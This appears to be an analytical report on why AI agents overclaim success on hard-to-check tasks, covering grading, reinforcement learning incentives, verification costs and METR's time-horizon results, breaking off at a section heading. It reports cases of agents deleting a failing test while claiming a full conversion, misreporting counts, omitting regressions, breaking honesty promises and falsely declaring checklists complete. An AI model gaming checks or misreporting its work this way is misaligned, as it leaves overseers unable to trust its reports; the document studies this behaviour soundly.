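# Hard-to-verify agent tasks and the incentive to overclaim success

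## How AI agents are graded and what counts as an overclaim

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps using tools. It reads and edits files, searches the web, runs code and reacts to the results. Companies and researchers now give agents work that would take a skilled person days. When an agent stops, it writes an account of what it did, and the person who set the task often reads little else. Researchers have documented many cases in which the account made the work sound more successful than it was. One explanation is that the harder a task is to check, the stronger the incentive to make a confident false claim of success, so training on such tasks will teach agents to make false claims.

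*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the research organisation Transluce, gives a small example from real use. A coding agent was removing an automatic-commit feature from a program and had to update the integration tests, which check that the program's parts work together. One test was failing, and the agent deleted it. The agent noted the deletion in its written reasoning, judged that most of the core functionality was intact, and decided to write a brief summary and mark the task as complete. The summary included the line "Integration Tests Converted" with a green tick, and listed sixteen converted tests in the file from which the agent had deleted one.

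The *transcript* is the full record of what the agent did: its tool calls, their results and its messages. The *final report* is the closing summary, including the tick. A *grader* is the person or system that scores the work, in training or in use. Here, the grader was the user. A grader who read only the final report would have credited the agent with a full conversion. Running the remaining tests would not have helped much, because the awkward one no longer existed. Someone had to look at the transcript or the old version of the file to discover that the conversion was incomplete.

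### From scores to habits

Developers train agents largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a grader gives the attempt a score (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more probable. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) sets this out formally. A run is a sequence

τ = (o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, o_T, a_T),

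where o₀ is the task prompt, each a is something the agent produces, such as a tool call or a final response, and each later o is what comes back from the environment. The agent receives one reward R(τ) when the run ends and nothing before that. Training maximises J(θ) = E[R(τ)], the average reward over the runs that a model with parameters θ produces. The final report is usually a_T, the last item in the sequence, so it belongs to the behaviour that the reward strengthens or weakens.

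Suppose a model attempts a task four times, and the grader gives two attempts a 1 and two a 0. Many training methods compare each attempt with the group's average, here 0.5, so the successes come out at +0.5 and the failures at −0.5. The algorithm then makes everything in the successful attempts more likely, including useful edits, pointless detours and the phrasing of the report. *TRCA* (2026) points out that a success-or-failure score at the end cannot reliably separate the contributions of individual actions. Over many attempts, whatever tends to accompany high scores becomes a habit. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) notes that a model can take actions that consistently earn reward without reasoning about the reward process at all.

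A lot therefore hangs on the grader, and graders differ in the evidence that reaches them.

A test suite is a set of programs that run the agent's code and compare the output with the expected output. The agent's final report does not affect the result. However, the tests may not cover everything the user needs. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes visible tests, which exercise a program's features one at a time, from held-out tests, which combine those features as a real user would. An agent can pass the visible tests while missing the user's goal. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that code by Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the project maintainers' own tests in 38% of cases, yet none of the submissions that METR reviewed by hand was fit to merge as it stood. The model is long out of date, but the result shows a limitation of the tests. An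 agent with permission to edit the tests can also change what they measure, as the agent in Zhang's example did.

Human raters could in principle inspect all of an agent's work, but they have limited time and may lack the expertise, so they rely on the final report and a few spot checks. A reward model is a second AI model that developers train to predict human ratings, which lets them score far more runs than people could read. It tends to repeat the raters' mistakes, including any bias toward confident summaries.

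An AI judge is a language model with written instructions for grading. *Long-MDR* (2026), which trains research agents, uses a judge to score the final answer from 0 to 1 against a known correct answer. Unlike the fixed checks common in mathematics and coding, the judge can give partial credit for an incomplete list. But it needs a known correct answer, which much real research lacks. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) separates two choices in designing such a grader, namely what evidence it can inspect and how finely it assigns feedback. For example, a judge may read the whole transcript but return a single number. The choice of evidence matters most for false reports, because a convincing final response alone cannot show that the agent did the work.

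### The definition and its neighbours

An *overclaim* is a statement in the final report that credits the agent with more work, success or certainty than its transcript supports. A checker looks for overclaims by comparing the report with the transcript and looking for contradictions. Smyth and colleagues use nearly the same standard in OverclaimBench, their test of overclaiming. They point out that the standard requires no inference about intent and does not depend on whether the task succeeded.

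Good work can therefore come with an overclaim. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, describe an agent that created four new to-do files and reported that the number of pending items had risen from 6 to 14. Its own directory listing showed 10. The agent had saved the files properly, and its only error was a count that was wrong in its favour. An agent that gives up halfway and says so has not overclaimed, even if its work is poor.

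If an agent writes "all tests pass" and the transcript shows that it never ran them, that is an overclaim even if the tests would pass, because the statement implies that somebody ran them. Yang and colleagues distinguish claims that the records contradict from claims that merely go beyond them, and they warn that a lack of support does not prove a statement false. The judging instructions printed in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* count both kinds as overclaims. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, counts a report only when the agent's records contradict it. Rates from studies with different standards are not directly comparable.

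*AgentSWE* marked nine reports as unsupported under that strict standard, and all nine claimed completion. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. Carelessness alone should also produce some reports that understate what the agent achieved. But the numbers are small, and a report that admits failure makes fewer claims of success for the records to contradict.

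Four other things look like overclaims and are easy to confuse with them.

*Silent omission* means leaving a failure out of the report without denying it. In *AgentSWE*, the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash recorded four regressions, places where its delivered version had got worse, but omitted all four from its report. An omission may mislead a reader as much as an overclaim, even though the report contains no false sentence about the failure. Zhang found omissions harder to detect because a judge has to check the entire transcript for what is missing.

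An *honest error* is a false statement that the transcript supported. For example, an agent runs every test it has, sees them pass and reports that the code works, but a hidden test later fails. If an agent instead misreads its own evidence, as with the miscounted to-do files, its false statement is an overclaim even if the mistake was innocent. Calling a statement an overclaim therefore does not imply that the agent meant to deceive.

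*Hallucination about the world* concerns facts outside the agent's own work. In Yang and colleagues' sample, one agent explained some missing output by asserting that a tool called Fractor does not print its completion message in a trial run. The user then produced a trial run that included the message. Yang and colleagues include such false technical rules in their wider category of unfaithful reporting, but this claim was about how a tool behaves, not what the agent had done. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) similarly separates factual hallucination from deception, which it defines as a response that misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or the actions it took.

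*Deliberate lying* requires that the agent make a statement it knows is false. The clearest evidence comes from written reasoning. In an experiment by Højmark and colleagues, versions of OpenAI's o3 model from partway through training, before any safety training, broke an explicit promise of honesty to a supervisor to complete a coding task, and their reasoning often stated this choice explicitly. Such evidence is usually missing or ambiguous. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, reports that he has not seen Anthropic's models lie in a direct and obviously intentional way. But he also describes requiring an agent to declare, before it could stop, that it had thoroughly completed its task and gone through a checklist. The agent sometimes declared this when it was untrue, which he calls clearly a lie. It is easier to establish from outside that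 such a statement is an overclaim than that it is a deliberate lie, which is the main advantage of defining overclaims without reference to intent.

The same essay, from April 2026, introduced the term *apparent-success-seeking*. Greenblatt uses it for a fairly general tendency of models to aim at looking successful, even when that makes them less successful or less honest. Anyone with the transcript can check an overclaim, whereas apparent-success-seeking is a hypothesis about what produces many overclaims, along with skipped steps and tests that make the work look better than it is. Greenblatt calls the idea speculative. He bases it mostly on his own work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, on tasks that were harder and less routine than most users' tasks, and he suspects a jumble of learned heuristics more than a single conscious aim. He thinks the main cause is poor incentives from the grading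 of hard-to-check tasks. Zhang started from the term in a survey of 8,600 coding sessions, which found severe overselling in under 2% of the public ones.

### Claims about actions and claims about quality

An agent can make *action claims* about what it did, such as "I read every file" or "I ran the tests", and *quality claims* about how good the result is, such as "the analysis is sound" or "this release is ready to ship". The two kinds of claim need very different amounts of checking.

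A program can often check an agent's claim about its own actions. Smyth and colleagues asked agents to review collections of files and counted a file as touched if the agent's tool results included at least one line found in no other file in the collection. If an agent claims to have read forty files in full but its tool results contain lines from only thirty, the claim is false, and checking this doesn't require understanding the files.

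Claims about quality can rarely be checked against the transcript, though it sometimes shows that one was an overclaim. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that tested a rebuilt plugin against a simulated client and then assured the user that it would start without hanging. The test had never touched the real services, and the plugin hung the next time the user tried it. But suppose an agent writes a long market analysis, reads every source it lists, and calls the result sound when a subtle flaw in its reasoning has ruined it. If nothing in the transcript reveals the flaw, the definition classes the statement as an honest error. The transcript is therefore weakest as a standard where the work is hardest to judge, and a low measured rate of overclaiming on such work would offer only limited reassurance.

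### The argument in five premises

*Verification cost* is the time, money or expertise needed to find out, with a stated reliability, whether someone did a task well.

1. People give agents more and more work that is costly to verify.
2. On such work, graders rely more on the agent's final report.
3. A false claim of success therefore pays more, compared with an admission of failure.
4. Training reinforces what pays.
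5. Verification does not improve fast enough to cancel this.

*Conclusion:* overclaiming will persist or grow.

Each premise can fail while the others hold. Agents could take on ever harder tasks that remain easy to check, such as proofs that a computer can verify line by line. Graders who cannot check a report could discount it, so a confident claim would bring little reward. Training could reward honest admissions more. OpenAI, for example, gave its gpt-5-thinking model tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for saying that it could not complete them. Developers could keep hard-to-check tasks out of training, although habits from other tasks might still carry over. Verification could also improve quickly, especially if AI systems do the verifying. *Scalable oversight* is the general name for methods meant to let weaker supervisors reliably judge the work of stronger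 AI systems.

Agents could also overclaim for a reason that the five premises leave out. Smyth and colleagues raise the possibility that training tasks took little enough effort that models always did the work they reported. Training would then never have separated doing the work from claiming to have done it, and false reports would appear only later, when users set longer and more tedious tasks. In that case, training would never have rewarded a false claim, and even a grader that could detect every lie would have found none.

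## Which tasks are hard to verify, and whether the gap is growing

The argument assumes that people are giving agents more and more tasks that take a lot of effort to verify. That effort depends partly on how sure the grader wants to be. A manager can skim a budget in five minutes and notice a missing page, but finding a wrong exchange rate in one of the formulas might take all afternoon.

A verification cost therefore needs a stated reliability. The *catch rate*, d, is the probability that the grader rejects a false claim of success. The *false-alarm rate*, f, is the probability that the grader rejects a true one. The verification cost is the least that someone must spend to reach a given d without exceeding a given f. Both rates are needed because a grader could catch every false claim without checking anything, simply by rejecting every claim.

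Suppose an agent delivers a report containing thousands of figures, and one in twenty is wrong. A reader who compares n randomly chosen figures with their sources will find at least one error with probability 1 − 0.95ⁿ. Ten comparisons give a 40% chance, 45 give 90%, and 90 give 99%. If each comparison takes four minutes, raising the chance from 90% to 99% doubles the work from three hours to six. If only one figure in 200 is wrong, a 90% chance takes about 460 comparisons, or 31 hours. An agent that makes fewer mistakes can therefore take longer to check, although its unchecked reports do less harm on average.

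### What makes checking expensive

Checks usually take the least effort when a program can run them. Otherwise, someone has to read the work. *VeriHarness* (2026), which describes a system for checking agents' output, notes that agents on long tasks increasingly produce reports and spreadsheets whose correctness takes substantial work to assess. A program can confirm that the columns of a sales forecast add up, but it can't as easily judge whether the assumed growth rate is sensible.

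A large number of steps can also make verification more work. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), a study that trained agents on office work, successful runs typically took 30 to 40 rounds of tool use. If each of 40 steps had an independent 1% chance of going wrong, about a third of all runs would contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.33). A reviewer may have to read the whole transcript to find it. But if the mistake shows in the result, the extra steps add no work for the grader. The graders in this study check only the final state, such as the contents of the files the agent had to produce.

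A task can be hard to verify because the grader doesn't receive the evidence needed to judge it. *Veritas* (2026), which concerns software that writes checks for agent tasks, lists what a check might draw on: the task statement, the initial state of the files and data, the agent's messages and tool calls, and the final state. Each benchmark determines which of these the check receives. Suppose an agent should have asked a customer's permission before cancelling an order. The final state shows a cancelled order either way, so a grader who sees only that state cannot tell whether the agent asked.

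Other tasks are hard to verify because their results arrive late. It may take a year to learn whether a research direction was worth pursuing, and training that needs thousands of scores cannot wait that long for each one. The grader has to predict how the work will turn out, and the prediction may be wrong even if the grader reads every page.

Experts may also disagree about what counts as good work. If two qualified referees reach the same verdict on only 70% of manuscripts, one referee's verdict cannot predict another's with 95% reliability. More referees would make the average verdict steadier, but the majority could still be wrong. On such tasks, grading may not become highly reliable however much is spent on it.

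Finally, checking a task can be nearly as hard as doing it. The logic problem 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a long list of conditions. Anyone can confirm that a proposed choice works in one pass through the list, but there is no comparably simple way to confirm a report that no such choice exists. Similarly, a lawyer can quickly confirm that a court case an agent found is relevant, but may have to repeat the search to test the claim that there are no other relevant cases.

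### Long tasks and hard-to-check tasks

Long tasks often have several of these features, but length is an imperfect guide to how hard a task is to verify, since a long task can be easy to check and a short one difficult.

| | Cheap to check | Costly to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Short** (minutes or hours of human work) | Repairing a function whose correct outputs are known | Scoring a philosophical argument |
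| **Long** (days of human work or more) | Re-creating a program against its known outputs; writing a proof that a computer can check | Writing a market analysis; running an open-ended research project |

MirrorCode, a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, belongs in the lower left cell. An agent has to re-create an existing program, which could take a person weeks. A grader can run both versions on the same inputs and compare the outputs, which takes little human effort however long the new program is.

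Machine-checked proofs are an even clearer case. In October 2026, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026), OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that solving 3-SAT takes exponential time. The refutation came with a proof in Lean, a language in which a small program can check every logical step. Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. People still have to read the theorem's statement and the definitions behind it to confirm that it means what they think it means, but they can leave the proof to the computer. An agent gains nothing by describing a broken proof confidently, because the description doesn't affect the check.

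Scoring a philosophical argument is easier than verifying the score. A person might read a two-page argument and mark it in twenty minutes. One could check the mark by asking other philosophers, but they may disagree, and nobody can confirm their marks by running a program.

The market analysis in the lower right cell has both problems. It contains many claims, some of them about the future, and its value depends on judgements about which competent analysts would disagree. The argument about overclaiming applies most strongly to tasks in the right-hand column, whatever their length, so evidence that agents can work on longer tasks doesn't by itself support the first premise.

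### Three meanings of "the gap"

Several different claims go under the heading of a growing gap between what agents do and what people can verify.

Claims about the gap can refer to three different things. A *performance gap* means that agents do better on tasks that are easy to check than on tasks that are hard to check. A *cost gap* means that the cost of doing the work falls faster than the cost of checking it. A *coverage gap* means that people check a shrinking share of the work they hand to agents.

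Suppose a job takes a person 40 hours to do and 4 hours to check. An agent that brings the doing close to zero opens a wide cost gap. Whether a coverage gap follows depends on how many jobs people hand over. A reviewer who works 40 hours a week can check ten jobs, so ten jobs a week leave nothing unchecked, while a hundred leave 90% unchecked. In general, with N jobs, v hours of checking per job and H hours of reviewers' time, the largest share that people can check is

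s = H / (N × v),

or 100% if that comes to more than one. Coverage holds up if reviewers' hours grow as fast as N × v, or if better tools reduce v quickly enough.

If agents are noticeably worse at hard-to-check work, people have a reason to keep that work for themselves, which would make the first premise less true. But where people delegate it anyway, agents will fail more often and so have more failures to misreport.

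### METR's update of November 2026

The best-known measure of how much agents can do comes from METR. It measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR first estimates how long a human expert takes on each task, then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates a model's chance of success to the length of the task. One can write the curve as

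P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's time horizon and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives one half.

In the original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the task length at which a model succeeded 80% of the time was roughly a fifth of its 50% horizon, which corresponds to a β of about 0.86. With the same β, a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would succeed on 80% of 8-hour tasks and about 12% of 400-hour tasks. These are hours of human work, and the agent may need far fewer.

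*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published on 20 November 2026, is based on evaluations of publicly available models. The new suite adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

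At that pace the horizon grows about tenfold in a year (2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10). The 2025 study found a doubling time of about seven months, which gives a little over threefold growth in a year. By January 2026, METR (2026) had already put the doubling time since 2023 at about 131 days, or 4.3 months. That same month, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative, as she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

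Most of this trend concerns tasks in the left-hand column of the table. METR built its earlier suites from software tasks that a program could score. The update also included tasks that call for judgement, and models' results on these were weaker. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of these tasks. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

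METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. It also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on these design tasks, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Faisal writes that no model cleared the bar on judgement-heavy work. This disagreement illustrates how hard such tasks are to verify. When a program scores a task, a borderline result is still a number on one side of a threshold, but here the result depends on what several researchers would be willing to use, so a slightly stricter or more generous reading changes whether a model is reported as clearing the bar.

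It is also hard to say whether the performance gap is growing, because agents improved over the year on both easy-to-verify and hard-to-verify tasks, and there is no common scale for comparing the two rates. METR has a doubling time for the easy-to-verify tasks but only a few verbal grades for the hard-to-verify ones. Matt Putz, a contributor to the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

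Even the trend on checkable tasks has become harder to measure. In January, METR noted that its suite had relatively few tasks left that the latest models could not do. When a model passes almost every task, its score gives little indication of how much more it can do. Cotra describes the resulting uncertainty for Claude Opus 4.6, whose time horizon METR estimated at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite also had far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and METR had guessed the human time for many of the long ones because timing people for days is expensive.

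With so few informative tasks, the choice of statistical method can noticeably change the estimates. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and older models' horizons by less. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimates the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty for AI hardly changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose almost linearly elsewhere. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

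These problems affect the growth rate less than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's results while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's human times were all wrong by as much as individuals typically differ from one another. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The trend could still be biased if METR recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, because their times would make those tasks look shorter than they would be for a typical expert. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this.

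### Does ease of checking explain the performance gap?

AI may be improving faster on easily verified tasks because reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, and developers can produce millions of scores cheaply when a program does the grading. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures, all based heavily on programming and mathematics. It notes that developers have deliberately targeted these areas and that programs can easily verify correctness in them, so progress on harder-to-verify tasks may not have accelerated as much.

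Partial credit helps too, especially on hard tasks. If every attempt fails, a pass-or-fail grader gives each a 0, and training has nothing to reinforce. In the office-work study, an attempt that met eight of ten conditions could score higher than one that met three.

Results from real work are consistent with a large performance gap, but they do not show that difficulty of verification causes it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the models, including the two that lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Real assignments differ from benchmark tasks in many other ways. They depend on unwritten context, the instructions may be vague, and the person who set the task may change their mind.

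OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, measures how agents perform in the company's own research. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports from OpenAI's internal figures that agents completed 46% of tasks that take two to four hours. They succeeded on 79% of jobs that involved checking on training runs, but failed on 75% of complex coding jobs for inference, the process of running a trained model. Inference code can be checked by measuring its speed and comparing its outputs with those of an older version, so the low success rate suggests that difficulty, scale or unfamiliar code can matter more than whether a check exists.

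Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses the same data to argue that benchmarks select for tasks on which a machine can judge success, and so exaggerate what agents can do in practice. He extrapolates from METR's chart to a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability for the best models in September 2026, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which works out at about 12 minutes. OpenAI's 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours suggests a 50% horizon of perhaps three hours, some fifteen times its 80% horizon. In METR's 2025 data the ratio was about five. If OpenAI's two figures describe the same mix of work, its agents fail fairly often even on short tasks and success then declines slowly with length, so something besides length is causing many failures. The cause could be that the work is hard to check, but it could equally be missing context or requests that nobody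 could have fulfilled.

One researcher tested several explanations directly on METR's tasks and got a mostly null result. For each task and model, the researcher compared the actual success rate with the rate predicted by the model's time-horizon curve. If a model solved a task in 70% of attempts where the curve predicted 50%, the task was easier for AI than its length suggested. The researcher averaged these differences over four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. GPT-5.4 then explored each task's environment and rated the task on about 25 properties, such as whether the agent could easily check its own score, whether it could improve its answer in small steps, and whether the task resembled likely training tasks.

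Three combinations of properties had looked most promising in advance, including one adapted from Greenblatt's suggestion that agents do best on software tasks that are easy to verify and need few new ideas. All three had small effects with wide margins of error, and one effect was the opposite of what was expected. Only one of the other properties, whether known approaches were enough to solve the task, reached statistical significance, and it did so barely and on just one of the measures.

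This counts against any simple formula for where agents do well, but it is weak evidence about the table's two columns. A program could grade every task in the data, so the study only compared easy-to-check tasks with one another. The properties it used to describe checking also covered whether the *agent* could measure its progress during the task. An agent may be unable to see its score even when the grader has a complete hidden test suite. The researcher still believes that agents' abilities are very uneven, and suspects that much of the unevenness is explained by how close a task is to the training tasks and whether the agent can improve in small steps.

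### The "Measurability Gap"

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) makes the most developed case for a widening cost gap. It models the arrival of highly capable AI in terms of two costs. The *cost to automate*, c_A, falls exponentially as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow. The *cost to verify*, c_H, falls much more slowly because it depends on human time, experience and the wait for feedback. The *Measurability Gap*, Δm, is the difference between what agents can do and what people can afford to verify. It determines the *verifiable share*, s_v, the part of agents' output that people can afford to confirm is useful.

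The cost to automate a task (c_A) and the cost to verify it (c_H) divide work into four zones. Work in the Safe Industrial Zone is cheap to automate and affordable to verify, while work in the Runaway Risk Zone is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. Work in the Human Artisan Zone is hard to automate but affordable to verify, and work in the Pure Tacit Zone is both hard to automate and too expensive to verify. If c_A falls while c_H barely moves, tasks in the Pure Tacit Zone that become cheap to automate move into the Runaway Risk Zone.

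Suppose an agent does a job for $400 and checking the work costs another $400, so checking is half of the total. If the agent's price drops to $40, checking still costs $400 but makes up 91% of the $440 total. Companies under pressure to save money will look first at the cost of checking.

Catalini and colleagues argue that skipping verification can become "privately rational". Suppose an agent fails on 5% of jobs and each failure costs the company $2,000. The company's expected loss is $100 per job, so it wouldn't buy even a perfect check for $400. If each failure also costs other people $20,000, the total expected loss is $1,100 per job and the check would be worthwhile overall, but the company still bears only $100 of that loss. Laws that made the company pay for the rest would change its decision even if the check still cost $400.

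Two further mechanisms in the model reduce the supply of human checkers. Junior staff traditionally learn by doing routine work, so companies that automate this work train fewer of the experts they will later need as reviewers. Senior experts also turn their knowledge into training data for the systems that replace them. Both mechanisms are plausible, but they would probably take years to have much effect, since today's reviewers keep their expertise for some time.

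The paper is theoretical, and its main conclusion depends heavily on its assumptions about the two costs. If one falls exponentially and human limits keep the other high, a widening gap follows almost directly. The introduction gives no measured rate for either cost. It also predicts, without data, that AI systems able to search and combine human knowledge on a vast scale will transform the global economy within 12 to 24 months. The paper's best historical evidence is that the first popular AI products produced chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can judge in seconds. But these were also among the things that early models could do at all, so the pattern does not show that verification cost held back everything else.

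Catalini and colleagues say that any task someone can reduce to a metric is open to automation. They argue that having a metric doesn't necessarily make the automated work easy to check, because an agent can score well on it without doing what people wanted. A support agent, for example, can close many tickets without solving the customers' problems. The Measurability Gap therefore depends on how often the available metrics are poor, which will vary by occupation.

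The most important assumption is that people do the verifying. The paper warns that AI systems that check other AI systems may share their blind spots, and whether such reviewers can reliably lower the cost of verification is a large, separate question. But a fixed program can also verify work, and the cost of running it falls with the price of computing, as the cost of automation does.

### Moving work into the checkable column

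With formal proof, a mathematician who once needed months to read a long proof may now need only to study the theorem's statement and let Lean check the proof. For this kind of mathematics, c_H has dropped sharply while the work has become more ambitious, contrary to the model's assumption.

Most work has no formal definition of success like a theorem statement, but developers have built automatic checks for tasks that resemble ordinary office work. The environment in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* covers 27 categories, including spreadsheets, slides, scheduling and web browsing, none of them software engineering. Each of its 403 usable tasks comes with a program that inspects the final state and scores it condition by condition. These programs cost almost nothing per run, but they cover only part of what a manager would care about. A set of slides, for example, can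 meet every condition and still be unpersuasive.

Such checks take work to build and can be wrong. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) contains 77 long tasks across 13 fields, from life sciences to map-making. Agents work for up to three hours, and a program scores their progress every 30 minutes. The developers had to fix three defects that stopped some tasks from producing any score. The repeated scoring also exposed results left over from earlier checks and hidden grading data that leaked from one phase to the next. An agent that found the leaked data could have passed without doing the work, so the developers had to audit successful runs for this.

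The time it takes to build a grader matters less when the grader checks many attempts. A grader that takes ten hours to build adds 36 seconds per attempt if developers use it a thousand times in training. A customer who wants a single market analysis would use the grader only once, and would do better to spend those ten hours reading the analysis. Work can therefore become checkable in training while similar work in everyday use stays as hard to check as before.

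*Veritas* addresses this problem by automating verifier construction. Its software writes a verifier from the task statement and initial files before any agent attempts the task, without a reference solution, official tests or correct labels. The verifier later returns a pass, a fail or no verdict. If this works well on new tasks, even a one-off job could have its own test. The difficulty then shifts to the task statement, because a request for "a convincing strategy" gives the software little to turn into a test. If the verifier often returned no verdict, the customer would still have to read the work.

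### How much hard-to-check work people delegate

The first premise concerns the work people give to agents, and there is little direct evidence about that. An earlier instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), from September, describes researchers who use agents throughout the day, often in several sessions at once, and whose total usage is rising rapidly. It reports that OpenAI's agents can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, under human direction. People still judge which ideas and results to pursue. This is good evidence that agents are receiving longer and more complex work. It doesn't show whether that work is harder to check, because success is usually easiest to specify for well-defined tasks.

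Udinmwen reports that some researchers run up bills of $23,000 a day on coding agents. Nobody could read everything that agents do in a day for that much money, so researchers must rely on tests, samples, other software or the agents' own summaries. We can't tell from the bills how much of that work is hard to check. To measure the coverage gap accurately, companies would need to record, for a random sample of delegated jobs, how long a proper check would take and whether anyone did one.

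Hard-to-check work can outgrow a company's capacity to review it even if it stays the same share of what agents do. If a company goes from 100 agent jobs a week to 1,000, and a fifth of them are hard to check throughout, the number of hard-to-check jobs rises from 20 a week to 200. Unless the company finds ten times as many hours for review or makes each check much faster, it will have to accept more of those jobs without a full check.

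## Why graders rely more on the agent's report when checking is hard

According to the second premise, a grader who accepts a job without fully checking it gives more weight to the agent's final report. A small model shows that whether a sensible grader should do this depends on how often agents admit failure.

Suppose agents attempt 1,000 tasks and succeed on 600. The grader first runs its own check on each result, then reads the agent's report. The check never fails good work (f = 0), and it catches a share d of the bad work. Agents always report their successes, but when they fail, they admit it half the time and claim success the other half. The share of failures that agents admit is the *disclosure rate*, q, which is 0.5 here.

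With a catch rate of 0.95, the check removes 380 of the 400 failures. Of the 620 attempts that pass, 600 are good, so the grader should put the chance of success at 600/620, or 0.968. Agents admit ten of the 20 remaining failures, which leaves 610 attempts that passed the check and came with a claim of success. The claim raises the grader's estimate to 600/610, or 0.984, an increase of less than two percentage points.

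With a catch rate of 0.10, the check removes only 40 failures. Now 960 attempts pass, and the grader's estimate is 600/960, or 0.625. Agents admit 180 of the 360 remaining failures, which leaves 780 claims of success and an estimate of 600/780, or 0.769. The same claim now raises the estimate by 14 percentage points.

In general, if p is the share of attempts that succeed, Bayes' rule gives

P(success | passes the check and claims success) = p(1 − f) / [p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − d)(1 − q)].

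The numerator is the good work that passes the check. The denominator adds the bad work that the check misses (1 − d) and the agent doesn't report (1 − q). Leaving out the factor (1 − q) gives the estimate from the check alone.

The formula is easier to interpret as odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

odds of success = p/(1 − p) × (1 − f)/(1 − d) × 1/(1 − q).

The final odds are 1.5 × 20 × 2, or 60 to 1, with the strong check and 1.5 × 1.11 × 2, or about 3.3 to 1, with the weak one. The agent's claim doubles the odds in both cases, but the strong check multiplies them by 20 and the weak check by only 1.11. On a logarithmic scale, where these factors add up, the claim supplies 19% of the grader's new evidence with the strong check and 87% with the weak one.

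Relying more on the report therefore means that the report makes up more of the evidence, though it does not always raise the estimate by more. If only 5% of attempts succeed, a claim of success raises the estimate from 0.51 to 0.68 with the strong check, but only from 0.06 to 0.10 with the weak one. A grader who expects failure and cannot check the work should stay sceptical whatever the agent claims. The premise matters most for hard-to-check tasks on which agents succeed fairly often.

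The model also assumes that agents are as likely to admit the failures the check misses as the ones it catches. If agents mostly admit obvious failures, such as a program that crashes, the check would catch many of those anyway. The claim would then deserve less weight than the model gives it when q is 0.5.

Real disclosure rates vary, but 0.5 is a reasonable starting point. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) sorted 1,730 failed customer-service runs by the agent's last message. The agent admitted that it could not finish or transferred the customer in 753 runs, claimed success in 616, and was ambiguous in the rest. Excluding the ambiguous runs, agents disclosed 55% of failures. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a study of agents that keep building on their own code, agents reported 52% of their failed steps as complete without naming a failing check or missing requirement.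 If they also reported every successful step this way, such a report would multiply the odds of success by 1/0.52, or about 1.9. With the weak check, it would raise the grader's estimate from 0.625 to 0.76. The increase would be smaller if agents also added caveats to successful work.

### If every agent claims success

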